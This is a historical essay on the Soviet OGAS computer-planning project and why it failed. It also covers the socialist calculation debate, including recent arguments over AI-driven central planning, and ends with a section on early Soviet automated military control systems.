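Other scientists had their own plans. In 1962 the communications engineer Aleksandr Kharkevich proposed one national system to carry telephone calls, telegrams and computer data. Nikolai Kovalev, who ran Gosplan's computing centre, wanted a network of centres to serve the planners. The statistician Vasily Nemchinov proposed large state computing centres in cities such as Moscow, Kiev and Novosibirsk, where economists would bring their problems in person and wait for the results. Each plan gave the leading role to different institutions, and the government adopted none of them as a whole.

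### Glushkov's design

Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, thought Nemchinov's centres were already out of date. His institute had processed data sent by radio from a research ship in the Atlantic, so he saw no reason for anyone to travel to a computer. In November 1962 the president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, took Glushkov to see Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier. Kosygin told Glushkov to prepare a plan, which became the project later named OGAS.

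Most of this section comes from a memoir that Glushkov dictated to his daughter in hospital on 10 and 11 January 1982, less than three weeks before he died. Malinovsky, who published it, had worked with him on an early control computer and admired him. The memoir is detailed but gives only Glushkov's view of his opponents.

Glushkov headed a government commission and could visit any minister or sit in a corner of an office and watch officials make decisions. He spent a week studying how the Central Statistical Administration worked. He found statisticians and planners still using a 1939 type of mechanical calculator. In 1963 he visited at least a hundred sites, including factories, mines and collective farms.

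The first draft proposed a network with two levels. At the lower level, about 20,000 computing centres would process economic information where it arose. Large enterprises and ministries would have their own centres, and small enterprises would share centres. At the upper level, 100 to 200 centres in the big industrial cities would serve the lower ones and exchange data with each other. Peters, in his history of the project, counts a national centre in Moscow as a third level.

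The upper centres needed better connections than the telephone system could offer. Glushkov wanted to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok straight onto a tape in Moscow at full speed. If the tape held 20 million eight-bit characters and a telephone line carried 1,200 bits a second, sending it would take about 37 hours, although a tape drive of the period could read it in minutes. He therefore planned special broadband lines between the cities.

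Until then, a factory's figures had reached Gosplan through its ministry. In Glushkov's design, each factory's records would go into a data bank, which users could consult from anywhere in the network after an automatic identity check. A planner could look up a factory's stock of steel without asking the ministry. Peters adds that Moscow would decide who had access to what, but that users with permission could contact one another without going through Moscow. A supplier might therefore learn about a customer's shortage without waiting for the news to pass through both their ministries. Directors could still have entered false figures, but ministries could no longer have made the figures look better before Gosplan saw them.

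The memoir explains much more clearly who could see the data than who would make decisions. Glushkov developed mathematical models for managing the economy, and the network would supply them with regular data. The network's layout suggests that factories would go on running their workshops, the city centres would combine figures from many factories, and the ministries and Gosplan would use the models to prepare plans. This is an inference, because officials later removed the economic part of the proposal. Glushkov says that they burned it as top secret, and that his institute had no copy and could not reconstruct it.

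Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic money. If the network recorded each payment, officials would find it harder to hide bribes or stolen funds. Keldysh advised him to drop this part because it would only stir up controversy, and the models could work without it. Glushkov agreed and wrote to the Central Committee separately about electronic money. The committee discussed the letter several times without reaching a decision.

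Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over three five-year plans. He expected the first five years to cost 5 billion and return more than that, so the programme could pay for itself. By the end of fifteen years, he expected it to have returned at least 100 billion. Soviet national income in the mid-1960s was a little under 200 billion roubles a year, so the average cost of about 1.3 billion a year would have been less than 1 per cent of it. Engineers could count the buildings, lines and machines needed to estimate the cost, but the return depended on how much better managers would do with the new information, which nobody had measured. Glushkov called his figure conservative, but the memoir gives no calculation behind it.

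Glushkov warned Kosygin that OGAS would be more complicated than the nuclear and space programmes combined, and that it would work only if the state organised and funded it in the same way.

### How officials cut the plan down

Glushkov's commission removed the economic part of the plan, kept the network, and submitted the plan to the government in June 1964. The main opponent was Vladimir Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, who had turned Kantorovich away twenty years earlier. Starovsky argued that Lenin had founded the administration and that it was doing its job well. By Glushkov's account, Starovsky persuaded Kosygin, who had become premier that autumn, that the administration's figures were enough to run the state. In November the government gave the project to Starovsky's administration to revise.

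The revision took two years. The administration studied the paperwork in two remote offices, Arkhangelsk in the far north and Nukus in Central Asia, and counted the incoming reports and letters. Calculating machines needed about 50 sorting or arithmetic operations for each character. The statisticians assumed that a computer would need ten times as many, so they multiplied the number of incoming characters by 500 and concluded that each office needed a computer capable of 2,000 operations a second.

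Glushkov found this ridiculous. Dividing the result by 500 gives only four characters a second for each office, while the M-20, a Soviet computer of the late 1950s, already performed 20,000 operations a second. The statisticians had measured the old system's paperwork and then looked for a machine to process it, without asking what planners might learn if they could consult the factories' own records.

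A new commission rejected the revision. Glushkov proposed marking it unsatisfactory but going on to the technical design. The other members outvoted him, and the government told Gosplan to start again. Gosplan worked on the project until 1968 and then drafted a decree under which each ministry would build its own system. In theory, officials would join the systems later. Glushkov recalled that "everyone breathed a sigh of relief."

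News of American plans for computer networks revived the original idea at the end of the 1960s. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a Politburo member, and begged him not to set up another commission, but Kirilenko did. The commission proposed a powerful new state committee for improving administration, with ten to fifteen research institutes under it. According to Glushkov, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, was the only commission member who refused to agree.

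The Politburo met to decide on OGAS on 1 October 1970, a date given in an extract from Peters's book in *su* (2016). The two most important men were absent. Brezhnev was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin was in Cairo for the funeral of the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The funeral did take place that day, so this part of Glushkov's account is easy to confirm, but his report of the discussion is harder to check.

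According to Glushkov, Garbuzov said he had visited a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. Garbuzov said egg production had gone up, and that the country should automate all its poultry farms before thinking about a national system. Glushkov laughed, and Garbuzov told him off.

Glushkov remembered Garbuzov's speech as a joke, but it contained a reasonable objection. A farm could check whether a computer helped by counting its eggs before and after installing it, but nobody could test whether the network would return the promised 100 billion roubles before paying for it. Garbuzov was asking for something like the rule Glushkov believed in and used at his own institute, which was to break a long project into stages that were each useful on their own.

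Garbuzov's counter-proposal reduced the new state committee to a department of the existing State Committee on Science and Technology. The government would build a network of computing centres, but without the models for managing the economy. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted that not accepting the whole project might be a mistake, but he thought such a big change was too difficult for the time being. Glushkov replied that the economy would run into serious trouble in the second half of the 1970s and that the leaders would have to return to the question. The Politburo adopted the counter-proposal.

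Two years later Glushkov heard a further explanation, that Garbuzov had told Kosygin the party's Central Committee would use the new body to check up on Kosygin's decisions. If the story is true, it is a clear case of an official rejecting better information because of who else would receive it. But Glushkov heard it second-hand, long after the meeting. He may also have been too ready to see plots. He suspected that the CIA had misled the Central Committee about computers to hold back the Soviet economy, but offered no real evidence.

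In November 1970 Kirilenko offered Glushkov a senior post in charge of the reduced programme. Glushkov refused because he expected the programme to fail and did not want to take the blame. His decision was understandable, but it left other people in charge of a version of OGAS that he distrusted. He did agree to supervise the main institute's research.

A party congress endorsed OGAS in 1971, and the name survived. When officials tried to remove it from the next congress's documents, Glushkov saved it by again proposing to build the ministries' systems first and join them later. In December 1981 the party newspaper *Pravda* published an article in which he called for a system "for the whole country". The next month, an aide to the defence minister visited him in intensive care and asked whether the minister could help, and Glushkov replied, "Ask him for a tank!"

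### Separate systems and the factory at Lvov

Meanwhile, the government was putting computers into enterprises and ministries on a large scale. Official statistics record about 400 ASUs of all kinds in 1966–70 and about 2,300 in 1971–75. A little over a third of the 1971–75 systems served enterprises. Others served ministries and regions or controlled industrial processes such as smelting. The office systems mostly did the routine record-keeping described earlier, and few calculated what the enterprise should produce.

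One of the best-known early systems was at a television factory in Lvov, in western Ukraine. Glushkov lectured there in the summer of 1965, and the factory's director, Stepan Petrovsky, invited him to build a computer system to manage mass production and promised his full support. Glushkov sent his colleague Vladimir Skurikhin with a team of fifteen. They spent most of two years in Lvov, often working more than twelve hours a day, before the system went into operation. Its designers won a Ukrainian state prize in 1970.

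We cannot tell from the prize how much the factory gained, and Malinovsky gives no figures for output or costs. But the system worked well enough for the team to develop a more general version, the Kuntsevo system, for other engineering plants. Conditions at Lvov were unusually favourable because the director had asked for the computer, could order his own staff to supply the data, and would use the results himself. He also did not need any other ministry to share its records.

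Glushkov then tried to make the Kuntsevo system a standard. The government decreed that 600 systems in nine defence ministries be based on it. One ministry largely complied, another complied slightly, and the others had their own systems and did not want to change. Kitov had meanwhile found work in the defence industry and become chief designer of the Ministry of Radio Industry's computer system, which the government recognised as a model for all nine defence ministries.

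The lack of a standard made it much harder to join the systems later. If 50 ministries each have their own codes and record formats, data has to be translated between 1,225 pairs of systems. With a common standard, each ministry translates its own records only once. A fully equipped ministry also had less reason to pay for the change, because its computers already did what it wanted.

Participants disagreed about what all this had achieved. In 1967 Kitov told the Central Committee that more than ten years of work had produced little except talk, promises and a few demonstration projects, at great expense. Kitova and Kitov (2019) argue in *Anatoly Kitov and Victor Glushkov* that the Red Book and OGAS were not failures, because they influenced the later development of Russia's digital economy. Vladimir Kitov is Anatoly's son, so the article is partly a defence of his father. The projects trained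 specialists and spread the use of computers, but the ministries' systems, which OGAS was supposed to connect, remained separate.

### Too few computers and poor lines

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union did not have enough suitable computers. By a January 1970 count, it had about 5,500, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Lithuania had nine in 1968. Glushkov's design called for 20,000 centres, so giving each one a single computer would have taken more than three times the number available. In addition, most Soviet computers before the 1970s were built for scientific calculation, while planners needed machines that could store and sort large files. When Glushkov began, no Soviet factory was developing a computer for economic work, and he had to persuade designers to start.

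CEMI, which the government had created partly to develop the national system, was no better off. According to Baltic Worlds, it got its first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, in 1967 and put the machine in a local school because the institute had no building of its own. Its first "network" consisted of this computer and a more powerful one in Leningrad. The institute soon stopped working on the national system and returned to mathematical models.

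These shortages would have delayed any network for years, and Glushkov may well have been too optimistic about his timetable. But his budget was meant to pay for more machines and lines, so the shortage was partly a result of the decision not to fund him. A government with too few computers might build a small network first or connect only a few ministries, but it would have had no technical reason to destroy the economic proposals or let the ministries adopt incompatible systems, since a common design would have been cheaper. By the mid-1970s the country was producing ES series computers, based on the American IBM 360, and the ministries still did not connect their systems.

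### Cost and the market reformers

The price of 20 billion roubles worried Kosygin, and the economist Yevsei Liberman offered a cheaper alternative, which was to give enterprises more freedom and reward them for profit. According to e-flux's *The Great Accelerator*, Liberman said his reform would cost only as much as the paper it was printed on. Glushkov blamed Liberman and several other economists for turning Kosygin against him. The government adopted a version of the reform in 1965.

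The two plans were compatible in principle. A manager who is free to respond to prices can still use a computer, and a state that gives up some planning still needs statistics. But Glushkov wanted to solve the problem by giving the centre more information, while the reformers wanted to solve it by having the centre make fewer decisions. In 1965 a leader who had to prioritise one plan could reasonably prefer the reforms, which seemed to cost nothing.

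This helps to explain why the project stalled in the mid-1960s, but not the decision of 1970. Planners were already going back to direct orders by 1970, and Glushkov's main opponent at the Politburo was the finance minister. The leaders did not save the money in the end, since they spent large sums on separate ASUs, though they avoided the cost of connecting them.

### Guarded ministries and unregulated rivals

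Gerovitch blames the hierarchy of power for the failure of OGAS, as he does for the failure of the cybernetic projects in general. In his account, agencies slowed the reform to a halt with endless reviews and reorganisations. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his summary that the reformers relied on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". A passage reprinted by the American magazine Reason compares the industrial ministries to "separate fiefdoms" that did not want to share their information or their power to decide.

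If information is power in this sense, we would expect ministries to welcome computers they control but resist connecting them, and to object more to shared records than to the cables that carry them. The Soviet ministries did behave this way, installing ASUs by the hundred but keeping them separate. Similarly, the 1964 commission kept the network but removed the accounting and the models. Starovsky's position differed slightly from that of a ministry with hidden reserves. His administration was important because everyone else's figures passed through it, and planners who could look up a factory's records themselves would have needed it less. The evidence about motives is still thin, because it comes largely from the people the officials defeated.

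Peters agrees that institutions mattered more than technology, but he describes the problem differently. In the abstract of a paper he drafted in 2009, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, he blames the failure partly on "unregulated bureaucratic competition" and fights over resources. In this view, the Soviet state had too little control over its agencies to make them cooperate on the one plan they were supposed to carry out, so they competed for money and authority much as private firms compete for customers, but without the rules that limit firms.

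Peters's explanation, competition between agencies, covers cases that guarded information does not. The Defence Ministry refused to share its network because it feared for its budget. Garbuzov had no factory reserves to hide, but a strong new committee would have rivalled his ministry. Gosplan and the statisticians both held the project for years, although neither wanted the other to have it. Gerovitch's account works better for the industrial ministries, which had the most to lose from open records. The two explanations are compatible, since competing for resources gives an agency more reason to guard its figures.

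A determined leadership could sometimes overcome such rivalries, as it had for the atomic bomb and the space programme. Glushkov thought the difference was that Igor Kurchatov, who directed the work on the bomb, and Sergei Korolev, the rocket designer, could each go to a Politburo member who would settle a dispute at once, while he had no such patron. Their programmes also made simpler demands on the ministries, which had to give Korolev metal, money and engineers but did not have to let him read their accounts.

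## Would more computing power have made planning work?

Glushkov designed OGAS for machines much weaker than a modern phone. People who want to revive central planning can therefore argue that the Soviet Union simply tried too early:

1. Soviet planning failed because the calculation was too large.
2. Computers can now do the calculation.
3. So planning can now work.

"The calculation" combines three problems, which the earlier furniture factory example helps to separate. Working out that 20 desks and 60 stools is the best plan is a computing problem. But somebody first has to find out that a desk takes two units of timber and that the factory has 80 machine hours, which is a problem of obtaining data. Somebody also has to decide that a desk is worth 3 and a stool 2, which is a problem of choosing the goal. A faster computer directly helps only with the computing.

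### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not calculate rationally. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) sets out his argument at length, although it favours planning and aims to refute him. Mises agreed that people can judge directly how much they want a coat, and that a farmer living alone can choose between grazing and hunting because he sees what each requires and brings in. But a large economy has far too many machines, materials and half-finished goods for anyone to compare them this way. To find the cheapest way to build a railway, planners have to add up steel, land and labour in a common unit, which market prices provide. If the state owns all the machines, nobody trades them, so they have no prices, and Mises thought the planners would be "groping in the dark".

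In *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, gives the example of a builder who can make a floor from wood, ceramic or marble. If other people urgently need ceramic, its price rises and the builder switches to wood without having to know who needed the ceramic or why.

Many economists thought that Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already answered Mises. Before the First World War, they had shown mathematically that an efficient socialist economy and a perfectly competitive market must satisfy the same equations. Friedrich Hayek, a younger Austrian economist, pointed out in 1935 how hard it would be to solve so many equations. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1938 that planners could announce prices, see what ran short, and adjust the prices by trial and error instead of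 solving the equations on paper. CEMI's economists later proposed doing much the same inside a computer.

By the 1960s Lange thought computers had made even the trial and error unnecessary. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes him calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than half a second. A market takes months to correct a price and can overshoot, as the depot manager did when he ordered steel from week-old reports. But a computer can find the right prices in advance only if it already has data on how much of everything people would buy at each price, a condition that even Cockshott and Cottrell (1999) find far-fetched in *Economic planning, computers and labor values*.

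Hayek had meanwhile moved away from the argument about the number of equations. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he distinguished scientific knowledge, which an expert can write down, from "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Cosmos Institute gives the example of a farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains badly. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, goes out of date quickly, and is often hard for the people who have it to put into words. Prices let other people respond to it without learning it. Hayek also held that competition creates knowledge. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and nobody knew they were wrong until the company launched the Walkman in 1979.

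The economist Don Lavoie concluded in 1985 that the trouble with planning was that planners could not write the equations down, not that there were too many of them. He even criticised Hayek for mentioning the number of equations, because this suggested that better computers might help. If Lavoie is right, the first premise is false, and it does not matter whether the second is true.

### How quickly the calculation grows

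Soviet planners did not calculate everything. Cockshott and Cottrell cite an estimate that in the mid-1980s Gosplan, Gossnab and the ministries together tracked about 200,000 of 24 million products, or less than 1 per cent. The 24 million figure is twice Nove's count. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott repeats a Soviet economist's remark that the world's entire population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan.

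How long a computer needs depends enormously on the method. The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined general linear programming in an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet planners. For a problem with *n* variables and *m* constraints, solved to within an error ε, Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, gives the guaranteed number of steps as proportional to

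(*m* + *n*)¹·⁵ *n*² log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, *n*, computing time grows roughly as *n*³·⁵. A problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a less precise answer shortens this very little, because computing time grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables, one for each of Nove's products, in one second. But a coat in Smolensk has to be counted separately from the same coat in Moscow, because a plan that ignores location leaves out transport. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables, and computing a single plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

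Cockshott and Cottrell reach a very different result with an input-output table, which has only one way of making each good. They calculate how much labour each product takes, both directly and through its inputs. The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, needs about *n*³ multiplications for *n* products. But most of the table is empty, because each product directly uses only a small share of the others. A bakery buys flour and electricity, for example, but not ball-bearings. They assume that each product has *n*⁰·⁴ direct inputs, or 631 in an economy of 10 million products. A computer that stores only these entries can improve its estimates in rounds, as in the steel and coal example. Each round takes *n*¹·⁴ multiplications, and they allow ten rounds. If each round halves the remaining error, ten rounds cut it to about a thousandth.

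The table compares the methods on the faster machine that Cockshott and Cottrell assumed in 1999, which does 10 billion operations a second. The linear programming column uses Shalizi's exponent but leaves out the constant and the logarithm, so its figures are rough.

| Products | General linear programming (*n*³·⁵) | Gaussian elimination (*n*³) | Sparse table, ten rounds (10*n*¹·⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
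| 1,000 | 3 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 28 hours | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 million | 10 million years | 3,200 years | 6 seconds |

For Shalizi's 12 billion goods, the sparse method would take the same machine about 36 hours.

The sparse method is more limited, however, because planners need linear programming to choose between ways of making a product. Cockshott and Cottrell admit that linear programming is "forbidding" for millions of products, and they settle for a good plan that may not be the best one.

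Even for linear programming, the figure of a thousand years is probably much too high. The exponent of 3.5 comes from a guarantee that covers every possible problem, including the hardest. Taken literally, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ steps for 12 million variables, which would take a desktop computer doing 100 billion steps a second nearly two million years. Yet Shalizi reports that commercial software already solved problems of this size in minutes. In large practical problems, most of the coefficients are also zero, and the software takes advantage of this.

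Shalizi asked whether economic problems might have a helpful structure. He considered splitting the economy into parts that do not affect each other, and rightly rejected the idea because every part needs labour. But a table can be almost empty even when chains of suppliers connect every product to every other. Computer scientists have also since proved a better guarantee, with an exponent of about 2.4. It would reduce his thousand years to about six months, though so far the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

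His argument about fixed costs, such as the set-up time in the furniture factory, is stronger. Fixed costs make the problem non-convex, and no general method solves large non-convex problems quickly.

Cockshott's own planning method improves a plan through repeated adjustments instead of looking for an exact optimum. In the version he published with Cottrell, each product gets a score of 1 − *g*/*O*, where *g* is its target and *O* its output. A product at half its target scores −1, one on target scores 0, and one at double its target scores only 0.5. Moving resources from surpluses to shortages therefore usually raises the total score. The computer finds the input that limits each industry, puts whatever the industry cannot use into a reserve, and gives the reserve to the industries furthest below target. It then repeats the process. Cockshott estimated that planning for a million products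 would take 10 to 100 billion steps. He tested the method only on randomly generated economies. It at first left usable resources idle, so he added random disturbances to help it find better plans.

Later work supports his view on computing power. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) planned 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. He writes that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue.

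The arithmetic might not have been the main obstacle even in Soviet times. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* quotes a slightly generous estimate that the Soviet Union could perform 10 million operations a second in 1969. At that speed, the multiplications for the sparse table of 10 million products would have taken less than two hours. But the computer would also have needed to store 12 billion numbers, far more than any machine of the time could hold in memory, and someone would have had to collect them.

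### Where the figures would come from

A table of 10 million products with 631 inputs each has 6.3 billion entries. The Soviet Union had about 50,000 industrial establishments, so each would have had to supply an average of 126,000 figures, then correct them whenever a machine wore out or a worker found a better method. The blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent modelling.

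Samothrakis proposes asking managers how much milk they need to make one, two and three pounds of cheese, and having them update their answers every day. He assumes that everyone gains by cooperating, but Soviet directors often gained by exaggerating their needs. Shalizi points out that planners can allow for random errors in their figures but have no good mathematical way of dealing with lies.

AI weakens the part of Hayek's case that rests on knowledge people cannot state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and used driving as an example, yet cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute grants this and reports the argument of the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig that AI could record much more of such knowledge through cameras, sensors and language. The institute replies that AI could not match a bank manager who senses from a borrower's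 manner that something is wrong, because she is interpreting a person she knows in a community she lives in. This seems a weak example, since critics could once have said something similar about driving. The Walkman is a stronger one, because it had no sales before 1979 for AI to learn from.

*No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on the finance blog Streetwise Professor, raises a related objection about prices. It argues that an AI planner would learn what people want from records of what they buy and sell, but that those trades would stop once the planner allocated everything, and it would lose its source of data.

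The same post describes American electricity markets, where central computers already make good use of scattered knowledge. Power companies submit offers to supply electricity and buyers submit bids, for each location and sometimes for intervals of only five minutes. The grid operator then uses an optimisation program to choose which stations should run. The program can handle all-or-nothing choices such as whether to start up a station, so the fixed costs that worried Shalizi are manageable at this scale. But the figures come from companies that gain or lose money by them, while Gosplan would still have had only its directors' reports, even with the same software.

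Cockshott and Cottrell answer the objection about prices by keeping a market for consumer goods. The state would pay workers one token for each hour of work and mark each product with the hours it took to make. If a coat took 10 hours to make but demand was high enough for shops to charge 12 tokens, planners would order more coats. If shoes that took 5 hours sold only at 4 tokens, they would order fewer. Consumers' purchases would still provide data about what they want, and would also influence the plan's goal.

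The planners would use labour time as the common unit for machines and materials. Mises had rejected this because labour time undervalues scarce natural resources and cannot compare skilled work with unskilled work. Cockshott and Cottrell reply that planners can count the extra labour needed to obtain one more unit of a resource, and treat skill as a product that takes training time to make. Counting extra labour works for coal, which takes more labour to mine as the mines get deeper. It is less convincing for a river, because labour may not be able to increase its water. Kantorovich's shadow prices could value that water, but they require the linear programme that Cockshott and Cottrell had given up as too large.

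### Choosing the goal

A company can compare towels with nappies by how much profit each earns. Shalizi explains that planners cannot do this for a whole country because they set the prices themselves, so maximising profit would only reflect the values they had already assigned to the goods.

Cockshott and Cottrell would let citizens vote on broad questions, such as how much labour to devote to health care. Shalizi objects that planners would then have to fill in millions of details, which also involve choosing between people's interests. A vote for more health care does not settle whether the next clinic should be in Moscow or Novosibirsk. Planners could use computers to show voters what each choice would require, but voters could still disagree about which to make.

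Shalizi does not think markets solve this problem fairly either. They give weight to people's wants in proportion to their money, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's need for food.

Some Marxist writers cite Walmart and Amazon as evidence that large-scale planning already works. Both companies plan on a huge scale, but they aim for profit and can use outside prices to judge their decisions. Shalizi accepts that planning can work within such limits and expects the limits to widen as computers improve.

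### The revival of 2026

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu argued that AI might serve a planned economy that had never been realistic "until now". INDEP, a network that promotes democratic economic planning, reprints an extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). According to Streetwise Professor, Sandbu expects AI to predict who wants, needs or can produce what, and to do so better than prices can. This goes further than Lange's claim, because AI would supply the data as well as do the arithmetic. Sandbu is addressing the right problem, which is how to get the data, but his system would still have to learn from people's purchases.

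Nikolaev's *ИИ-коммунизм* (2026) ("AI communism"), published by the Russian state news site Vesti, reports that Chinese economists, some of them connected with state planning, regard AI as a remedy for the shortages that occurred under Gosplan. The report summarises a Russian business outlet's account of an article in *The Economist*. It is evidence that some Chinese economists are interested, but it describes no model or trial and gives little detail about what they would build. It also quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI could match supply and demand as they change but that large language models tend to concentrate data.

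Chinese economists do not all agree that more computing power would make planning work. *Zhou Tianyong* (Farquharson, 2026) introduces its subject, an economist formerly at the Communist Party's Central Party School, under the headline "High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform". Zhou's earlier work linked official controls and insufficient use of markets to slower growth and excess capacity.

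In Russia, the economist Viktor Polterovich makes a more limited proposal in *Artificial intelligence and the development of collaboration mechanisms* (2026). He suggests that the state and private companies work together, using AI to coordinate national projects and domestic supply networks. This would be much more limited than a digital Gosplan because the private companies would remain.

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because useful knowledge is local, fleeting and private. DBx (2026), on the economics blog *Cafe Hayek*, quotes the statement with approval. The company added that anyone who tries to gather knowledge for a single central intelligence faces the same difficulty. Some socialists also doubt central planning. FEE reports that the sociologist Vivek Chibber argued in the left-wing magazine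 *Jacobin* that socialism has a future but central planning does not.

### What the Soviet record can decide

Followers of Mises and Hayek dispute the claim that planning failed because the calculation was too large, but they can accept that computers can now do it. Shalizi disputes both claims. Cockshott and Cottrell argue that computers can now do the calculation, but they also propose labour tokens and votes, which suggests that they do not expect computing to be enough by itself.

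The Soviet record counts against the first premise, if it means that calculation was the main problem. Bargaining and changes of mind had already delayed plans in the 1930s, and growth slowed in the 1970s even as Gosplan, the ministries and enterprises installed computers. Growth might have slowed more without the computers, however. No one ever computed a plan for the whole economy in full detail, so the record also cannot show how such a plan would have worked with honest data.

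The Soviet record isn't a clean test of Mises's argument either. By the CIA's estimate the economy grew about 5 per cent a year in the 1950s, so the planners had some basis for their decisions. But Mises had denied that they could find the cheapest way to build a railway, and the economy could have grown even if they built railways at needlessly high cost. The planners also had some help from markets, since they could look up foreign prices and Soviet citizens earned wages and spent them in shops.

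The archives give a good deal of support to Hayek's claim that knowledge is scattered, but mostly through cases where people withheld what they knew. Managers who hid equipment or land knew exactly what they had and could have told Moscow. Knowledge that nobody could put into words would have left few documents, so the archives are a poor guide to how much it mattered.

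## Automatic weapons control and automated staff work

Computers were guiding Soviet missiles and fighters to their targets by the early 1960s. Computers that could help a staff collect reports, plan an operation and send out orders proved much harder to build. The army was still receiving prototypes of such a system when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Much of the evidence comes from secret texts that Soviet officers wrote for one another in the 1960s and that the CIA later obtained and translated. These are franker than most of what officers published openly, but their authors often had a project to defend or attack. The texts are also not fully independent of one another, since a Colonel Khabarov helped write three of those used here.

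### Who acts and who decides

The General Staff Academy's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1969) is a lecture that Khabarov and Major General Anureyev prepared in 1968. They classified control systems by how much people do in them. In an automatic system, the machine acts by itself and people only monitor it. Khabarov and Anureyev would allow this only for weapons and equipment, for example to steer a missile or maintain a rate of fire. In an automated system, the machine collects and transmits information and does calculations, but a commander still makes the decisions. They wanted automated systems for divisions, armies and fronts.

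A system is automated rather than automatic if a person makes the decision, however difficult the machine's work is. A computer that proposes a target for each of a hundred missiles may calculate far more than one that steers a single missile, but it is still part of an automated system if an officer decides whether to accept its proposals.

### Guiding a fighter to a bomber

Anureyev and Khabarov explained that weapons control was relatively easy to automate because numbers could express nearly everything that mattered, such as speed, altitude and coordinates. Staff work depended on relations between headquarters, branches and departments, which were very hard to formalize.

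One early success was Vozdukh-1M ("Air"), which a design bureau in Minsk built to guide fighters to bombers. Radars tracked both aircraft, a computer on the ground worked out where they could meet, and a radio link sent the course, altitude and speed to instruments in the fighter's cockpit. The pilot flew the aircraft and made the final attack.

The central calculation is short. Suppose a bomber is 200 kilometres due north of a fighter's base and flying east at 12 kilometres a minute, and the fighter flies at 20 kilometres a minute. After *t* minutes the bomber is 12*t* kilometres east and 200 north of the base, and the fighter has covered 20*t* kilometres. They meet when

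(20*t*)² = (12*t*)² + 200²,

which gives *t* = 12.5 minutes. The fighter should fly 250 kilometres on a heading of about 37 degrees, to a point 150 kilometres east of where the bomber is now. If the bomber turns, the radar supplies new positions and the computer repeats the calculation. A controller with a map could do the same, but every minute he spends on it puts the bomber 12 kilometres further on.

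By 1968, according to the lecture, whole units of the air defence forces had automated control systems, and fully automated systems were working successfully in missile units and fighter aviation. Anureyev and Khabarov gave no interception rates, so the claim of success rests on insiders' judgement.

Numbers are probably only part of the explanation, since Gosplan's reports were full of numbers too. The radar measured the bomber directly, so nobody who handled the figures had a reason to change them. Engineers could also test the system by sending up a target and seeing whether the fighter reached it.

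Narrow tasks also suited weak computers. According to computer-museum.ru's *History of Computer Engineering for Military Real-Time Control Systems in the USSR*, the designers' main advantage was that each machine had a few fixed jobs and worked on rough physical measurements. The machines could therefore store each number in few binary digits. Twelve digits can represent 4,096 values, enough to record distances of up to 400 kilometres in steps of about 100 metres.

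Different ministries and plants designed their own computers and shared little information, so by the late 1970s Soviet industry had produced more than 300 types of mobile military computer. Many were incompatible, which made them hard to connect. Managers also underestimated how much work programming took. In the 1960s, a program of 100,000 instructions required roughly a thousand person-years.

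### The control-time condition

Anureyev and Khabarov expressed the need for speed as an inequality:

*T*con + *T*act ≤ *T*crit

*T*con is the length of the control cycle, which is the total time needed to collect information, process it, decide, and send the order. *T*act is the time the troops need to carry out the order. *T*crit is the time after which the order no longer has its intended result, because the information behind it is out of date.

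Soviet officers expected a launcher for the American Lance missile to stay in one position for 20 to 25 minutes. If a Soviet rocket battery needs 10 minutes to prepare, fire and hit a launcher that leaves after 25, the control cycle can take at most 15 minutes. A staff that collects the report in 6 minutes, decides in 5 and sends the order in 3 would have one minute to spare.

A staff that halves its control cycle from 40 minutes to 20 has made a large improvement, but its rockets still hit an empty field. Speed helps against the launcher only once the whole cycle fits within the limit. A fuel inventory may stay useful for days, so a faster calculation saves work even if nobody urgently needs the answer. (For a retaliatory missile launch, the lecture's limits were a matter of minutes.)

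### The Opyt dispute

In the 1960s, the Leningrad Military District tested a computer system that mostly dealt with matters such as fuel inventory. Abramov and Savelyev (1964) and a third officer, Colonel Cheremykh, described the plan in *A System for the Collection, Processing, and Transmission of Information*. "Information posts" in regiments and garrisons would send figures by teleprinter to centres at larger headquarters, which would pass them to the district's computer. The computer would calculate, for example, how much aviation fuel the depots held or how many warheads the rocket troops needed for a year's training. The three officers chose tasks in which a computer would save time or improve accuracy. They warned that garbled input would stop the machine, or cause worse problems if nobody noticed the error.

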